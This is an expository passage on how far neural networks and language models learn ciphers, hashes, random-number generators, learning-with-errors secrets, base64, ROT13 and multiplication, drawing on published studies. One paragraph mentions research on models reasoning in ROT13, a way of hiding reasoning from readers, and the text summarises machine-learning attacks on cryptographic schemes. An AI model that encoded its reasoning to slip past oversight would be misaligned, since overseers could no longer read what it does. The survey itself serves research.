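Researchers have since trained similar networks on other ciphers. *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (2023) reports networks for nine to twelve of Simeck's 32 rounds. The nine- and ten-round networks outperform a full difference table. *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022) reports higher accuracy than earlier networks on reduced versions of these three ciphers.

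### Random-number generators with periodic digits

Transformers have done much better on the number generators that programs use for simulations and games. The simplest kind, a *linear congruential generator*, multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$$

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the sequence is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and so on. Odd and even numbers alternate, although the sequence looks irregular. The remainders after division by 4 repeat the cycle 1, 0, 3, 2. Whenever m is a power of two and the sequence has its longest possible period, the lowest binary digit repeats every two numbers, the next every four, the next every eight, and so on.

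Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that their models used these periods. In their basic setting, they trained on 100,000 sequences with the same modulus and tested on values of a and c absent from the training data. One layer with one attention head was enough for m = 2,048, where a random guess is right one time in 2,048. The model copied the low digits from 2, 4, 8 or more positions back, so its accuracy rose in steps at those positions. Larger models succeeded with moduli up to 2<sup>32</sup>. When the modulus was also new, they needed at least three layers and succeeded only up to 2<sup>16</sup>.

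*Permuted congruential generators* hide these patterns by shifting, combining and rotating the digits before they output each number. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, uses one by default. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer on about a million sequences of 513 numbers from several such generators with m = 2<sup>16</sup>. Given 512 numbers of a new sequence, it predicted the next one with over 90% accuracy, compared with 1 in 256 by chance. For a simpler generator that output only the top binary digit of each number, a model was right 95% of the time by the 256th output, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy still rose in steps at powers of two, so the scrambling had left some periodic structure in place.

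These successes are hard to extend to the generators that people use in practice. Tao and Barkeshli found that a model needs about ½√m numbers from a sequence before its accuracy passes 90%, which is 128 numbers for m = 2<sup>16</sup>. If the rule held for NumPy's default generator, where m = 2<sup>128</sup>, a model would need about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> numbers. Training also became harder as the modulus m grew. At m = 2<sup>20</sup>, a model that started from random parameters was still at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. It learned much better when it started from a model that had already learned a smaller modulus.

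Tao and Barkeshli describe their tasks as beyond published classical attacks, because their models didn't know the multiplier and the published attack assumes it is known. But that attack works on the full 128-bit generator from only 64 outputs, while Tao and Barkeshli's largest modulus was 2<sup>22</sup>. Permuted congruential generators also aren't designed to resist attack, and Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work.

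### Noisy sums with a secret

Many newer cryptosystems, including ones meant to withstand quantum computers, depend on a problem called *learning with errors*. The problem has a secret list of numbers, and each example consists of a public list of random numbers and a result. The result is computed by multiplying each public number by the corresponding secret number, adding the products, taking the remainder after division by a modulus q, and adding a small random error. If the secret is 1, 0, 1, the public numbers are 5, 12, 9, and q is 13, the sum is 14 and the remainder is 1. With an error of 1, the published result is 2.

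This puts the input first, and a network with the secret stored in its parameters could predict every result to within the error. The difficulty is in learning the secret, much like learning the hidden parities that gradient descent can't find.

In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on such examples. They counted a prediction as correct if it missed by no more than a tenth of the modulus, which a random guess achieves 20% of the time. Once a model reached about 30%, they could usually work out the secret from its predictions, so the model didn't have to learn the function completely. This worked for secrets of up to 128 numbers, but only if three of them were 1 and the rest were 0. A laptop could try all 341,376 such secrets of length 128. When the secret could contain any numbers, the models learned to predict the result for lists of two numbers with small moduli,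 but failed on longer lists.

*Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that the original SALSA attack trained on 2 million examples. With 50 million examples, each used 20 times, a transformer could find secrets with six ones among 64 numbers, for which there are about 75 million possibilities. The researchers also recovered secrets with 75 ones among 512 numbers, where there are far too many possibilities to try them all. But a conventional algorithm had first simplified the examples, which took about 42 million processor hours across their datasets. A four-layer transformer then had to find only the ones in the part the algorithm had left unsimplified, and no successful attack had more than eight of these. A conventional attack without a neural network had already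 recovered secrets with 60 ones among 512 numbers.

All these secrets are *sparse*, meaning most of their numbers are zero. Designers sometimes choose sparse secrets to speed up computation on encrypted data, but the standard hardness assumption is about secrets drawn uniformly from all possible values.

### Why a full-strength function gives no partial credit

In each of these successes, a network that had learned only part of the function had a lower loss than one that had learned nothing, so gradient descent could improve it gradually. A model of a linear congruential generator can lower its loss by one bit per number by learning that odd and even numbers alternate, then by another bit by learning the period of the next binary digit. In learning with errors, Wenger and colleagues saw accuracy rise in steps when they trained on the multiplication of single numbers, and they suggest that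 models first learn the cases in which the product exceeds the modulus only a few times. After five rounds of Speck, some output differences are still much more common than others.

A full-strength hash or cipher is designed to prevent such improvements. After enough rounds, changing any one input bit flips each output bit about half the time, so an almost correct network predicts no better than chance, as Marcus argued for SHA-1.

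More training data can make up for a weak signal, but the amount needed grows very quickly. For Speck, the network's advantage over guessing falls from 11.6 percentage points at seven rounds to 1.4 at eight, a factor of about eight. Detecting an advantage one-eighth as large takes about 64 times as many examples. If each further round reduced the advantage by the same factor, detecting it at 22 rounds would take roughly 2<sup>84</sup> times as many examples as at eight.

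Tao and Barkeshli overcame a weak signal by starting with smaller moduli. Training a network on SHA-256 one round at a time might similarly help it learn to compute the hash from the plaintext, but none of these studies tried it. Web pages rarely print hashes from versions with fewer rounds, so a language model wouldn't get this kind of training from ordinary web text.

### Controls for claims about full hashes

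If only the percentage of correct bits is reported, a network can seem to have broken a hash when it has learned nothing about it. One round of SHA-1 changes only 32 of the 160 output bits, so the hash of a random message already matches about 90% of the target hash. Goncharov's comparison with random messages makes this clear.

Plaintext that isn't random causes a similar problem. In ASCII, the standard code for English text, every lowercase letter begins with the bits 011. A network that ignored the hash could always output those three bits correctly and guess about half of the other five, for a score of around 69%. Knowing which letters are common would raise the score further. A simple control is to shuffle the hashes so that each one is paired with the wrong plaintext. If the network's score stays the same, it wasn't using the hash.

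The test plaintexts also have to be absent from the training data, and there have to be too many possible plaintexts to try one by one. Goncharov's network exactly inverted 60 of 1,024 hashes from five-round SHA-1 when the messages were only 32 bits long, but an ordinary program could search all 4.3 billion of those messages. The number of attempts behind a result also matters. In one set of tests, Alfarano and colleagues trained 16 networks and counted a secret as recovered if any one of them succeeded. *TAPAS* (2025), which provides shared datasets for attacks on learning with errors, likewise reports the densest secret recovered in each setting. Reporting the best result is reasonable for an attacker, who can check a guessed secret and needs only one success, but it overstates how well a typical training run does.

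### A language model that studied the designs

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's researchers had used the language model Claude Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude analysed the published designs, proposed ideas and tested them with experiments, rather than learning from a large set of plaintexts and ciphertexts. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that each result cost about $100,000 and that the AES work took roughly a billion tokens. The researchers mostly managed the project and checked the results, although Claude started looking for new ideas on AES only after one of them urged it to.

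The HAWK attack uses a symmetry that experts had missed in more than two years of review. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, calls it a meaningful break because it lowers the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108. The attack is practical only against HAWK-256, a deliberately small version. Claude also sped up the best known attack on seven of AES's ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* notes that this attack still needs an impractical number of chosen plaintexts. Aumasson thinks it may matter more that Claude found nothing stronger, let alone an attack on full AES. The Ukrainian outlet bin.ua, in *Anthropic використала Claude для виявлення раніше невідомих криптографічних атак*, adds that Claude improved some methods of analysing SHA-1, but doesn't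 mention a break of the full function.

These results don't help a model predict encrypted text on a web page. An improved attack on seven rounds of AES doesn't lower the loss on ciphertext from all ten, and a model can't do a billion tokens of reasoning before predicting the next one. The results do test the assumption that a function is one-way because nobody has published a way to invert it. For AES, that assumption survived another serious attempt to break the cipher. The weakness in HAWK is a reason for more caution about newer designs, which fewer people have studied.

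## Encodings and simple ciphers learned from web text

Language models have learned to read some text that looks as random as a hash. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a 2024 blog post, shows that a model can answer "What is the capital of Finland?" when the whole question is in base64, usually as well as it can in English. Models have also learned ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet.

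### Base64 and ROT13 letter by letter

Base64 splits the 24 bits of a three-letter word into four groups of six bits and represents each group with one character, so "cat" becomes "Y2F0". Each output character depends on at most two letters, and each block of four characters depends on only three. Anyone who knows where the blocks begin can therefore decode the middle of a long string without the rest.

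The main complication is that base64 encodes text three bytes at a time, so a word's encoding depends on where the word starts. "cat" alone becomes "Y2F0", but with a space in front of it, it becomes "IGNhdA==", which has no characters in common with "Y2F0". A model that learned base64 one word at a time would need to learn three versions of every word.

ROT13 moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, wrapping from z back to a, so "cat" becomes "png". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original. ROT13 is one of 25 *shift ciphers*, which differ only in how far they move each letter.

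With either scheme, the only serious difficulty for a model is learning the rule. Decoding takes about as much work as encoding, and a model can decode all parts of a string in parallel, so the number of layers hardly matters.

### How partial knowledge lowers the loss

Suppose a page contains a long base64 string that encodes English text in lowercase letters, without spaces. A predictor that knows only which 64 characters can occur has a loss of 6 bits per character, or 24 bits per group of four. The ASCII codes for lowercase letters run from 01100001 for a to 01111010 for z, so the first character of each group can only be Y, Z or a letter from a to e. The other three positions have similar restrictions, and a predictor can learn all of these patterns without decoding the string.

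| What the predictor has learned | Loss per four characters |
|---|---|
| Which 64 characters can occur | 24 bits |
| Which of them can occur at each position | about 14.5 bits |
| How often English uses each letter | about 12.5 bits |
| How to predict English at 1 bit per letter | about 3 bits |

A full-strength hash offers no such intermediate steps.

The last row also shows why decoding a base64 string can help a model predict it, even if the page never prints the plaintext. A model that can decode the string so far can use the patterns of English to predict the next characters. The same is true of ROT13, in which "the" always appears as "gur".

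Having many possible keys doesn't prevent this kind of progress. A *substitution cipher* replaces each letter of the alphabet with another in any order, so it has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> keys. *ALICE* (2025) describes a network that solves such ciphers and recovers the key. Its test keys were almost certainly absent from its training data. Each correct letter makes the rest of the message easier to guess, whereas a nearly correct key for a modern cipher can't be recognized as close.

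### Base64 inside a one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports signs of this partial knowledge in a one-layer transformer. The team broke down the activity of its 512 neurons into *features*, patterns of activity that each tend to respond to one kind of text. One feature responded to base64 strings and raised the probability the model gave to more base64. When the researchers looked for more features, this one split into three.

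One of the three responded to letters and another to digits. The difference came from how the software splits text into tokens. If one token is "7", the next can't be "8", because the software would have merged them into the single token "78". The model had learned to lower the probability of a digit after a digit, which slightly reduced its loss even on random strings.

The third feature responded strongly to "ICAg", which is base64 for three spaces. The researchers decoded the strings that activated it, and every one was readable text, usually computer code. The model could therefore distinguish base64 that encoded text from other base64. This requires only statistics like those in the second row of the table, so it doesn't show that the model could decode the strings.

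### Shift ciphers and how often the web mentions them

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that such skills depend on web text. GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 had to decode sentences in each of the 25 shift ciphers without writing out their steps. The prompt named the shift and gave an example. Of 100 ordinary news sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82% exactly for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 and about half for a shift of 13. It scored below 3% for every other shift, including 2% for a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 scored 21% for a shift of 13 and zero for the rest.

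The three shifts that GPT-4 could decode are also the three most common in C4, a large collection of web text. People use a shift of 13, known as ROT13, to hide spoilers on forums, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the simplest example. McCoy and colleagues found about 60 times as many mentions of a shift of 13 as of a shift of 2. Since a shift of 2 is no harder to undo than a shift of 3, frequency is by far the best explanation for why GPT-4 could decode a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2.

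Of the three, GPT-4 did worst on ROT13, even though it is by far the most common, so frequency doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4. They also point out that ROT13 appears mostly on forums, while the other two appear mostly in texts about ciphers. A model may learn more from an explanation with a worked example than from a spoiler hidden in ROT13, but the researchers didn't test this.

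GPT-4 failed on a shift of 2 when writing the answer directly, even though the prompt stated the rule in one sentence. This is relevant to whether a model could learn SHA-256 from its published specification, because a model that has a specification may still be unable to apply it.

### How likely the decoded text is

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on what the message said. In ROT13 it decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences, but only 13% when McCoy and colleagues replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the word order. Its mistakes tended to make the text more plausible. It changed "owl" to "own" in a sentence that ended "building a bridge of their owl", and "otters" to "others" in a sentence about a plan to collaborate with otters. With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could barely use, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

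Log loss encourages this behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{plaintext} \mid \text{ciphertext}) \propto P(\text{ciphertext} \mid \text{plaintext}) \times P(\text{plaintext})$$

If a predictor knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every plaintext but one, so the second factor makes no difference. A predictor that is unsure of the cipher still has many candidate plaintexts, and it lowers its expected loss by favouring those that are common in English. If it knows almost nothing about the cipher, famous quotations are a reasonable guess.

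This probably also explains why GPT-4 was better at decoding ROT13 than at writing it. It encoded 21% of ordinary sentences correctly and decoded 51%. For unlikely sentences, the figures were 11% and 13%. Recovering the plaintext from a hash is harder than computing the hash, but knowing English helps the model decode these ciphers.

Writing ROT13 can be difficult even for newer models. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that several open models, including DeepSeek-R1, failed to reason in legible ROT13, even with the letter pairs in the prompt. After a model was trained to do it, the English could be read from its intermediate and later layers.

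### Decoding with written steps

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested how much better GPT-4 decodes seven-letter words in shift ciphers when it works letter by letter. Without steps, GPT-4 decoded no words correctly for most shifts. When it wrote out each decoded letter before the full answer, its average accuracy rose to 32%.

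When told to work through the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each letter, GPT-4 did about as badly as with no steps. It needed the decoded letters in the text to build on, and the extra forward passes alone didn't help.

GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, probably because it could undo a shift of 25 by moving one place forward. A shift of 13 needs the most counting in either direction, but accuracy jumped there, so GPT-4 was also using what it had memorized about ROT13. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so its trouble was with moving around the alphabet rather than with the arithmetic.

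Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering, narrow these gaps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely. It did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 on likely messages, but worse with 12 on less likely ones. It also used far more reasoning tokens for 12, the rarer shift.

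### Rarer ciphers and longer strings

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models could work out a cipher's rule from three examples and decode a new message. The messages averaged 134 characters, and only exact answers counted. In the table, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are reasoning models, and DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3.

| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
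|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 83% | 32% | 73% | 60% |
| Atbash (a becomes z, b becomes y) | 75% | 15% | 59% | 79% |
| Polybius (a letter becomes its row and column in a grid) | 73% | 2% | 44% | 79% |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 7% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Vigenère (a keyword sets the shift for each letter) | 2% | 1% | 0% | 7% |

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The differences between ciphers are more informative. Swapping neighbouring characters is about as simple and local as a rule can be, but three of the four models could hardly undo it. A simple rule also has to be familiar for a model to undo it well, at least if the model hasn't had much practice at written reasoning.

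Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, found a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 98% of messages with a shift of 3 and 96% of those in Morse code, but none in Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a group of five As and Bs. The same model decoded 58% of messages in a cipher that Li and colleagues had designed themselves, so Maskey and colleagues' conclusion that models can decode only schemes that occur in their training text is too strong. They also report that the models decoded no RSA messages, although the encryption was easy to invert because its modulus was only 3233 (53 × 61).

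The most detailed measurements for base64 come from *Base64Bench*, an October 2025 evaluation in which models had to encode and decode 1,700 strings without tools or written steps. The strings were of 34 kinds, from common words to long random keys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was exactly right 75.9% of the time, and GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, was exactly right 65.8% of the time. Most models were better at decoding than encoding, as GPT-4 was with ROT13.

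Small models managed common words but failed on random strings, which suggests that they had memorized frequent pieces of base64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have learned something more general, because it decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters perfectly and encoded 42%, and none of those strings could have been in its training data. It may have learned a rule for converting the bits or a large table of three-character groups. Either would work on new strings, because base64 encodes each group of three characters separately.

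Length matters mainly because errors add up. If errors are independent, a success rate of 58% on 130 characters means about one error per 240 characters. At that rate, a model would decode an 800-character string without error less than 4% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to decode any random strings that long.

More recent models do well on ordinary messages. In a control test for *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal. Less common encodings may still be harder. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) reports worse results with base32 than with base64. Base32 turns five bytes into eight characters by a similar local rule, so its rarity is a likely reason, although its longer output may also contribute.

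### Whether models can do more than the authors

Software produced most of the base64 on the web. *Fast Forgiving Base64 Decoding with SIMD Instructions* (2026) uses typical examples as test files, taken from Sweden's internet domain records, the emails of the energy company Enron, and website logos. People who send an email attachment never need to read its encoded form, and very few could read it at sight.

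A model that decodes 130 random characters without writing out intermediate steps can therefore do something that hardly any of the people behind its training text could do unaided. This is only weak evidence against a human ceiling, because anyone with a pencil, the base64 table and enough patience can decode the string correctly. The model's advantage is in speed and memory. It is also less accurate than the software, which makes no mistakes on strings of any length. As with the games played by Stockfish, a model could surpass the people who posted the text without surpassing the program that generated it.

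It is also hard to say how much of the skill came from the encoded strings. The web has many tutorials on base64 and ROT13, and developers may have added exercises in later training. McCoy and colleagues counted pages that mention a cipher, whether or not they contain any encoded text, so their results can't show how much models learned from the encoded text itself.

Predicting base64 as it appears on a page differs from decoding a finished string. To predict the next characters of an encoded email, a model has to decode the earlier ones, guess how the sender continued, and encode the guess. Producing those characters required no prediction, because the sender wrote the email and software encoded the existing text. The accuracy tests don't measure a model's ability to combine decoding, guessing and encoding. That ability would show up as a lower loss on encoded English than on encoded random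 data.

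## Arithmetic that a calculator did

An invoice for 738 chairs at $462 each comes to $340,956. The person who sent it probably typed in the first two numbers and let a spreadsheet multiply them. Software also calculated many of the totals, percentages and currency conversions on web pages, so the people who wrote those pages didn't work them out themselves.

When a model predicting the invoice from left to right reaches the total, it has already seen both numbers and only has to multiply them. If it guesses evenly among the ten digits, it loses 3.3 bits per digit, or about 20 bits in all. This avoidable loss must come from an evaluation barrier or a learning barrier, and experiments with multiplication can partly separate the two.

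### One middle digit

Long multiplication adds up products of single digits in columns, starting from the right:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry from the right | Column total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8×2 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Tens | 3×2 + 8×6 | 1 | 55 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 7×2 + 3×6 + 8×4 | 5 | 69 | 9 |
| Thousands | 7×6 + 3×4 | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 7×4 | 6 | 34 | 4 |
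| Hundred thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, use an equivalent rule. If a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, then the column total t<sub>k</sub> and the written digit c<sub>k</sub> are

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10$$

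The 9 in the hundreds column depends on six of the nine possible pairs of digits, three directly and three through the carry, and those six pairs include every digit of both numbers. If the order were for 739 chairs, the total would be $341,418, with a 4 in the hundreds column. When two 1,000-digit numbers are multiplied, a digit in the middle of the product depends on about 500,000 pairs.

The sum is also harder to predict because carries move from right to left, but numbers are written with the highest digit first. The thousands column here comes to exactly 60, including a carry of 6 from the hundreds column. With a carry of 5, the total would have started with 339 instead of 340, so the model has to get that carry right before it predicts the second digit.

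### The first and last digits

The first digit is much easier to predict. A number in the 700s times a number in the 400s is between 280,000 and 400,000, so the product starts with a 2 or a 3. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Since 8 × 2 = 16, the product ends in 6.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, calculated how much a few input digits reveal about each digit of a product. For two three-digit numbers, knowing the first digit of each removes 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit, and knowing the last digit of each removes all the uncertainty about its last digit. No pair of input digits removes as much as 1% of the uncertainty about either of the product's two middle digits.

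A model can also learn the last digit in stages. Zero is the last digit of 27% of products, and learning how often each digit occurs lowers the loss from 3.3 bits to 3.0. Learning that a product is odd only when both numbers are odd lowers it to 2.2 bits, and learning to multiply the two numbers' last digits lowers it to zero. Partial knowledge lowers the loss far less for the middle digits.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites research in which models often got the first digit of a product right and the last digit wrong. One possible reason is that the earlier digits are always correct in training, but a model answering a question writes the last digit after its own mistakes in the middle digits.

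### Training on questions and answers

Dziri and colleagues tested models from early 2023 on multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%, and accuracy fell to nearly zero for longer numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems, most of them with two three-digit numbers or a four-digit and a two-digit number. It did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Continuing to train long after accuracy stopped improving cost $50,000 and didn't help with larger numbers.

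They also wondered whether tokenization caused the failure, since GPT-3's tokens can contain several digits. They trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million examples with numbers of up to four digits. It still couldn't multiply three-digit numbers.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that training on questions and answers doesn't teach models to combine simple steps systematically. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on fully worked examples didn't help it with larger numbers either. They suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks.

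### Taking the written steps away

A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a model to do much longer multiplications without writing out any steps. They started with GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters, and trained it to write the working before the answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360. They then removed the working a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, and continued training after each removal, until the model had to give the answer immediately.

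The table gives the percentage of products that were completely correct. The GPT-4 results come from prompting with five examples, without any fine-tuning.

| Model and method | 4×4 digits | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained without steps | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, writing steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
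| GPT-4, answering directly | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, writing steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

GPT-2 Small can't have memorized the answers, because it trained on 808,000 examples for each problem size and there are about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs of nine-digit numbers. Its success shows that even a small network can do the whole calculation without written steps. Ordinary training therefore failed on the same network because the calculation was hard to learn, not because the network was too small to do it.

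An evaluation barrier may begin with slightly longer numbers. GPT-2 Small still needed some of the steps for eleven-digit numbers, which Deng and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity. It got more than 70% right with the other steps removed.

These results have two limitations. The researchers wrote all numbers backwards, with the least significant digit first, so that the models produced the answer's digits in the same order as the carries. They also trained and tested each model on numbers of a single length, so the results don't contradict Dziri and colleagues' finding that models fail on sizes they weren't trained on.

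The removal also has to be gradual. In tests on seven-digit numbers, removing 16 tokens per pass through the data worked less well than removing 8, and removing steps from the end worked less well than removing them from the beginning. Web pages aren't ordered so that each new example of the same kind of problem includes slightly less working than the last.

### Where ordinary training gets stuck

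Bai and colleagues investigated why ordinary training fails. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers written backwards. It got every test product right when they gradually removed the steps during training, but less than 1% right when they trained it only on questions and answers. In the second case, about 81% of the individual digits were still correct.

The loss on each digit showed that the model learned the two lowest digits and the highest almost perfectly very early, and the third-lowest later. It never learned the other four. A twelve-layer model stopped improving at the same point.

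The researchers then changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the failed model, some input digits didn't properly affect the middle output digits that depend on them, while in the successful model they did. The successful model's first layer looked up pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each column. Column totals, such as the 69 in the chair example, were also much easier to recover from the successful model's internal numbers.

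Bai and colleagues therefore added a second loss that trained the network to represent the column total at each digit, and the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. But the column totals are themselves intermediate results that an invoice doesn't include, so someone has to calculate them for the training program.

Ordinary training can do better than in this experiment. Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Small, which was pretrained and then trained on ten times as many examples, reached 29% without intermediate steps. They also list results for MathGLM, a family of models trained for arithmetic. Without intermediate steps, the version with 100 million parameters got 56% of five-digit products right, and the one with 2 billion got 90%. Larger models with enough training may therefore overcome the learning barrier for numbers of moderate length.

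*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication needs long-range connections. The paper arranges the products of digits in a two-dimensional grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters is then enough to multiply. This is a good argument that the difficulty comes from writing numbers in a line. But a language model's training text is also written in a line, so the model would have to learn to build something like the grid itself.

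### How models add

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) finds that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. Height on the staircase gives a number's rough size, and the angle repeats at regular intervals. If one full turn covers ten numbers, for example, the angle gives the last digit. To add 7 and 5, a model can turn through seven tenths of a circle and then another five tenths, which leaves it at two tenths, the position for numbers ending in 2.

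Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account by changing the models' internal numbers and checking the effect on the answers. They found that the helix also plays a part in multiplication, but they explain the steps only for addition. Their explanation may be incomplete even for addition. Bai and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and others suggesting that language models also rely on rules of thumb.

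Repeating angles make some properties of a number easier to represent than others. In Bai and colleagues' successful model, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one face and the odd digits on the other. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports signs of a similar division in the mistakes of Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba. When the model got the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

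Whether the tens digit is odd or even is easier to work out than the digit itself. It depends only on the last digits of the two numbers and on whether their tens digits are odd or even, so there are 400 cases instead of 10,000. Predicting it correctly lowers the loss by about 1 bit. Bolton and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in two other Qwen models and none in small models from Meta and Google, so it isn't a general feature of language models.

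### Recent models, with and without help

Bolton and colleagues had models complete a bare equation in at most ten tokens, which is a fairly direct measure of what current small models can do without intermediate steps or tools. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right with two-digit numbers and 2.6% with three-digit numbers.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested larger models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba on multiplications in text, images and audio. It measured difficulty as the total number of digits in the problem times the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Accuracy was often close to zero on problems that scored above 100. The models could read or hear the numbers more than 99% of the time, so most of the errors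 were in the calculation.

Language models make mistakes even in addition when the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and "write just the answer". Most models already made some errors at 20 digits. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can do hidden reasoning before they answer, so their results don't show what a model can do in a single forward pass per token.

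Two kinds of mistake explained 88% of Claude's addition errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini's. In one, the model added the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few places. In the other, it carried wrongly where a column added up to exactly 9 or 10, as in 11 + 19 = 20. Bie and colleagues found that the carrying mistakes were roughly independent of each other. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 columns that add up to 9 or 10. If a model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, it avoids these mistakes in about 83% of such sums.

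A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better, because it usually wrote a short program to add the numbers. Its remaining errors came from not using the program or from copying the result incorrectly. Writing out the steps also helps, and raised GPT-4's accuracy on four-digit products from 4% to 77%.

A model has neither kind of help when it predicts the total on an invoice in training. It must predict the product one digit at a time, and the training objective scores each digit separately. The model can therefore lower its loss long before it can multiply, by estimating the size of the product and learning the rule for the last digit.

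*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows how a model can later become good at multiplication without learning to predict bare products. The researchers trained models on a mixture of examples with and without written steps. When only 10% or 25% of the examples had steps, a model that always chose the likeliest next token got almost nothing right. Sampling tokens at random from the model's probabilities instead raised accuracy in some runs to about the percentage of examples with steps. The model could apparently multiply when it started by writing the steps, but not when it started with the answer. Reinforcement learning then mainly taught the model to write out the steps, which made its responses longer and raised accuracy to about 100%.

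## Program outputs and logs

A calculator does one operation at a time, but a program can do millions before it prints anything. Programming tutorials, forum answers and published notebooks often show some code followed by its output. The author usually didn't work out the output, but ran the code and pasted in the result. For example, a page might show this Python program, followed by the number 26:

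```
x = 3
for i in range(5):
    x = (x * x + 1) % 1000
print(x)
```

The loop squares x, adds 1 and keeps the last three digits. It does this five times, so x becomes 10, 101, 202, 805 and finally 26. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over the numbers below 1,000 has a loss of about 10 bits on the output. It can do much better only if it has memorized the answer or computes it from the code.

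### Outputs that follow from the code, and logs that don't

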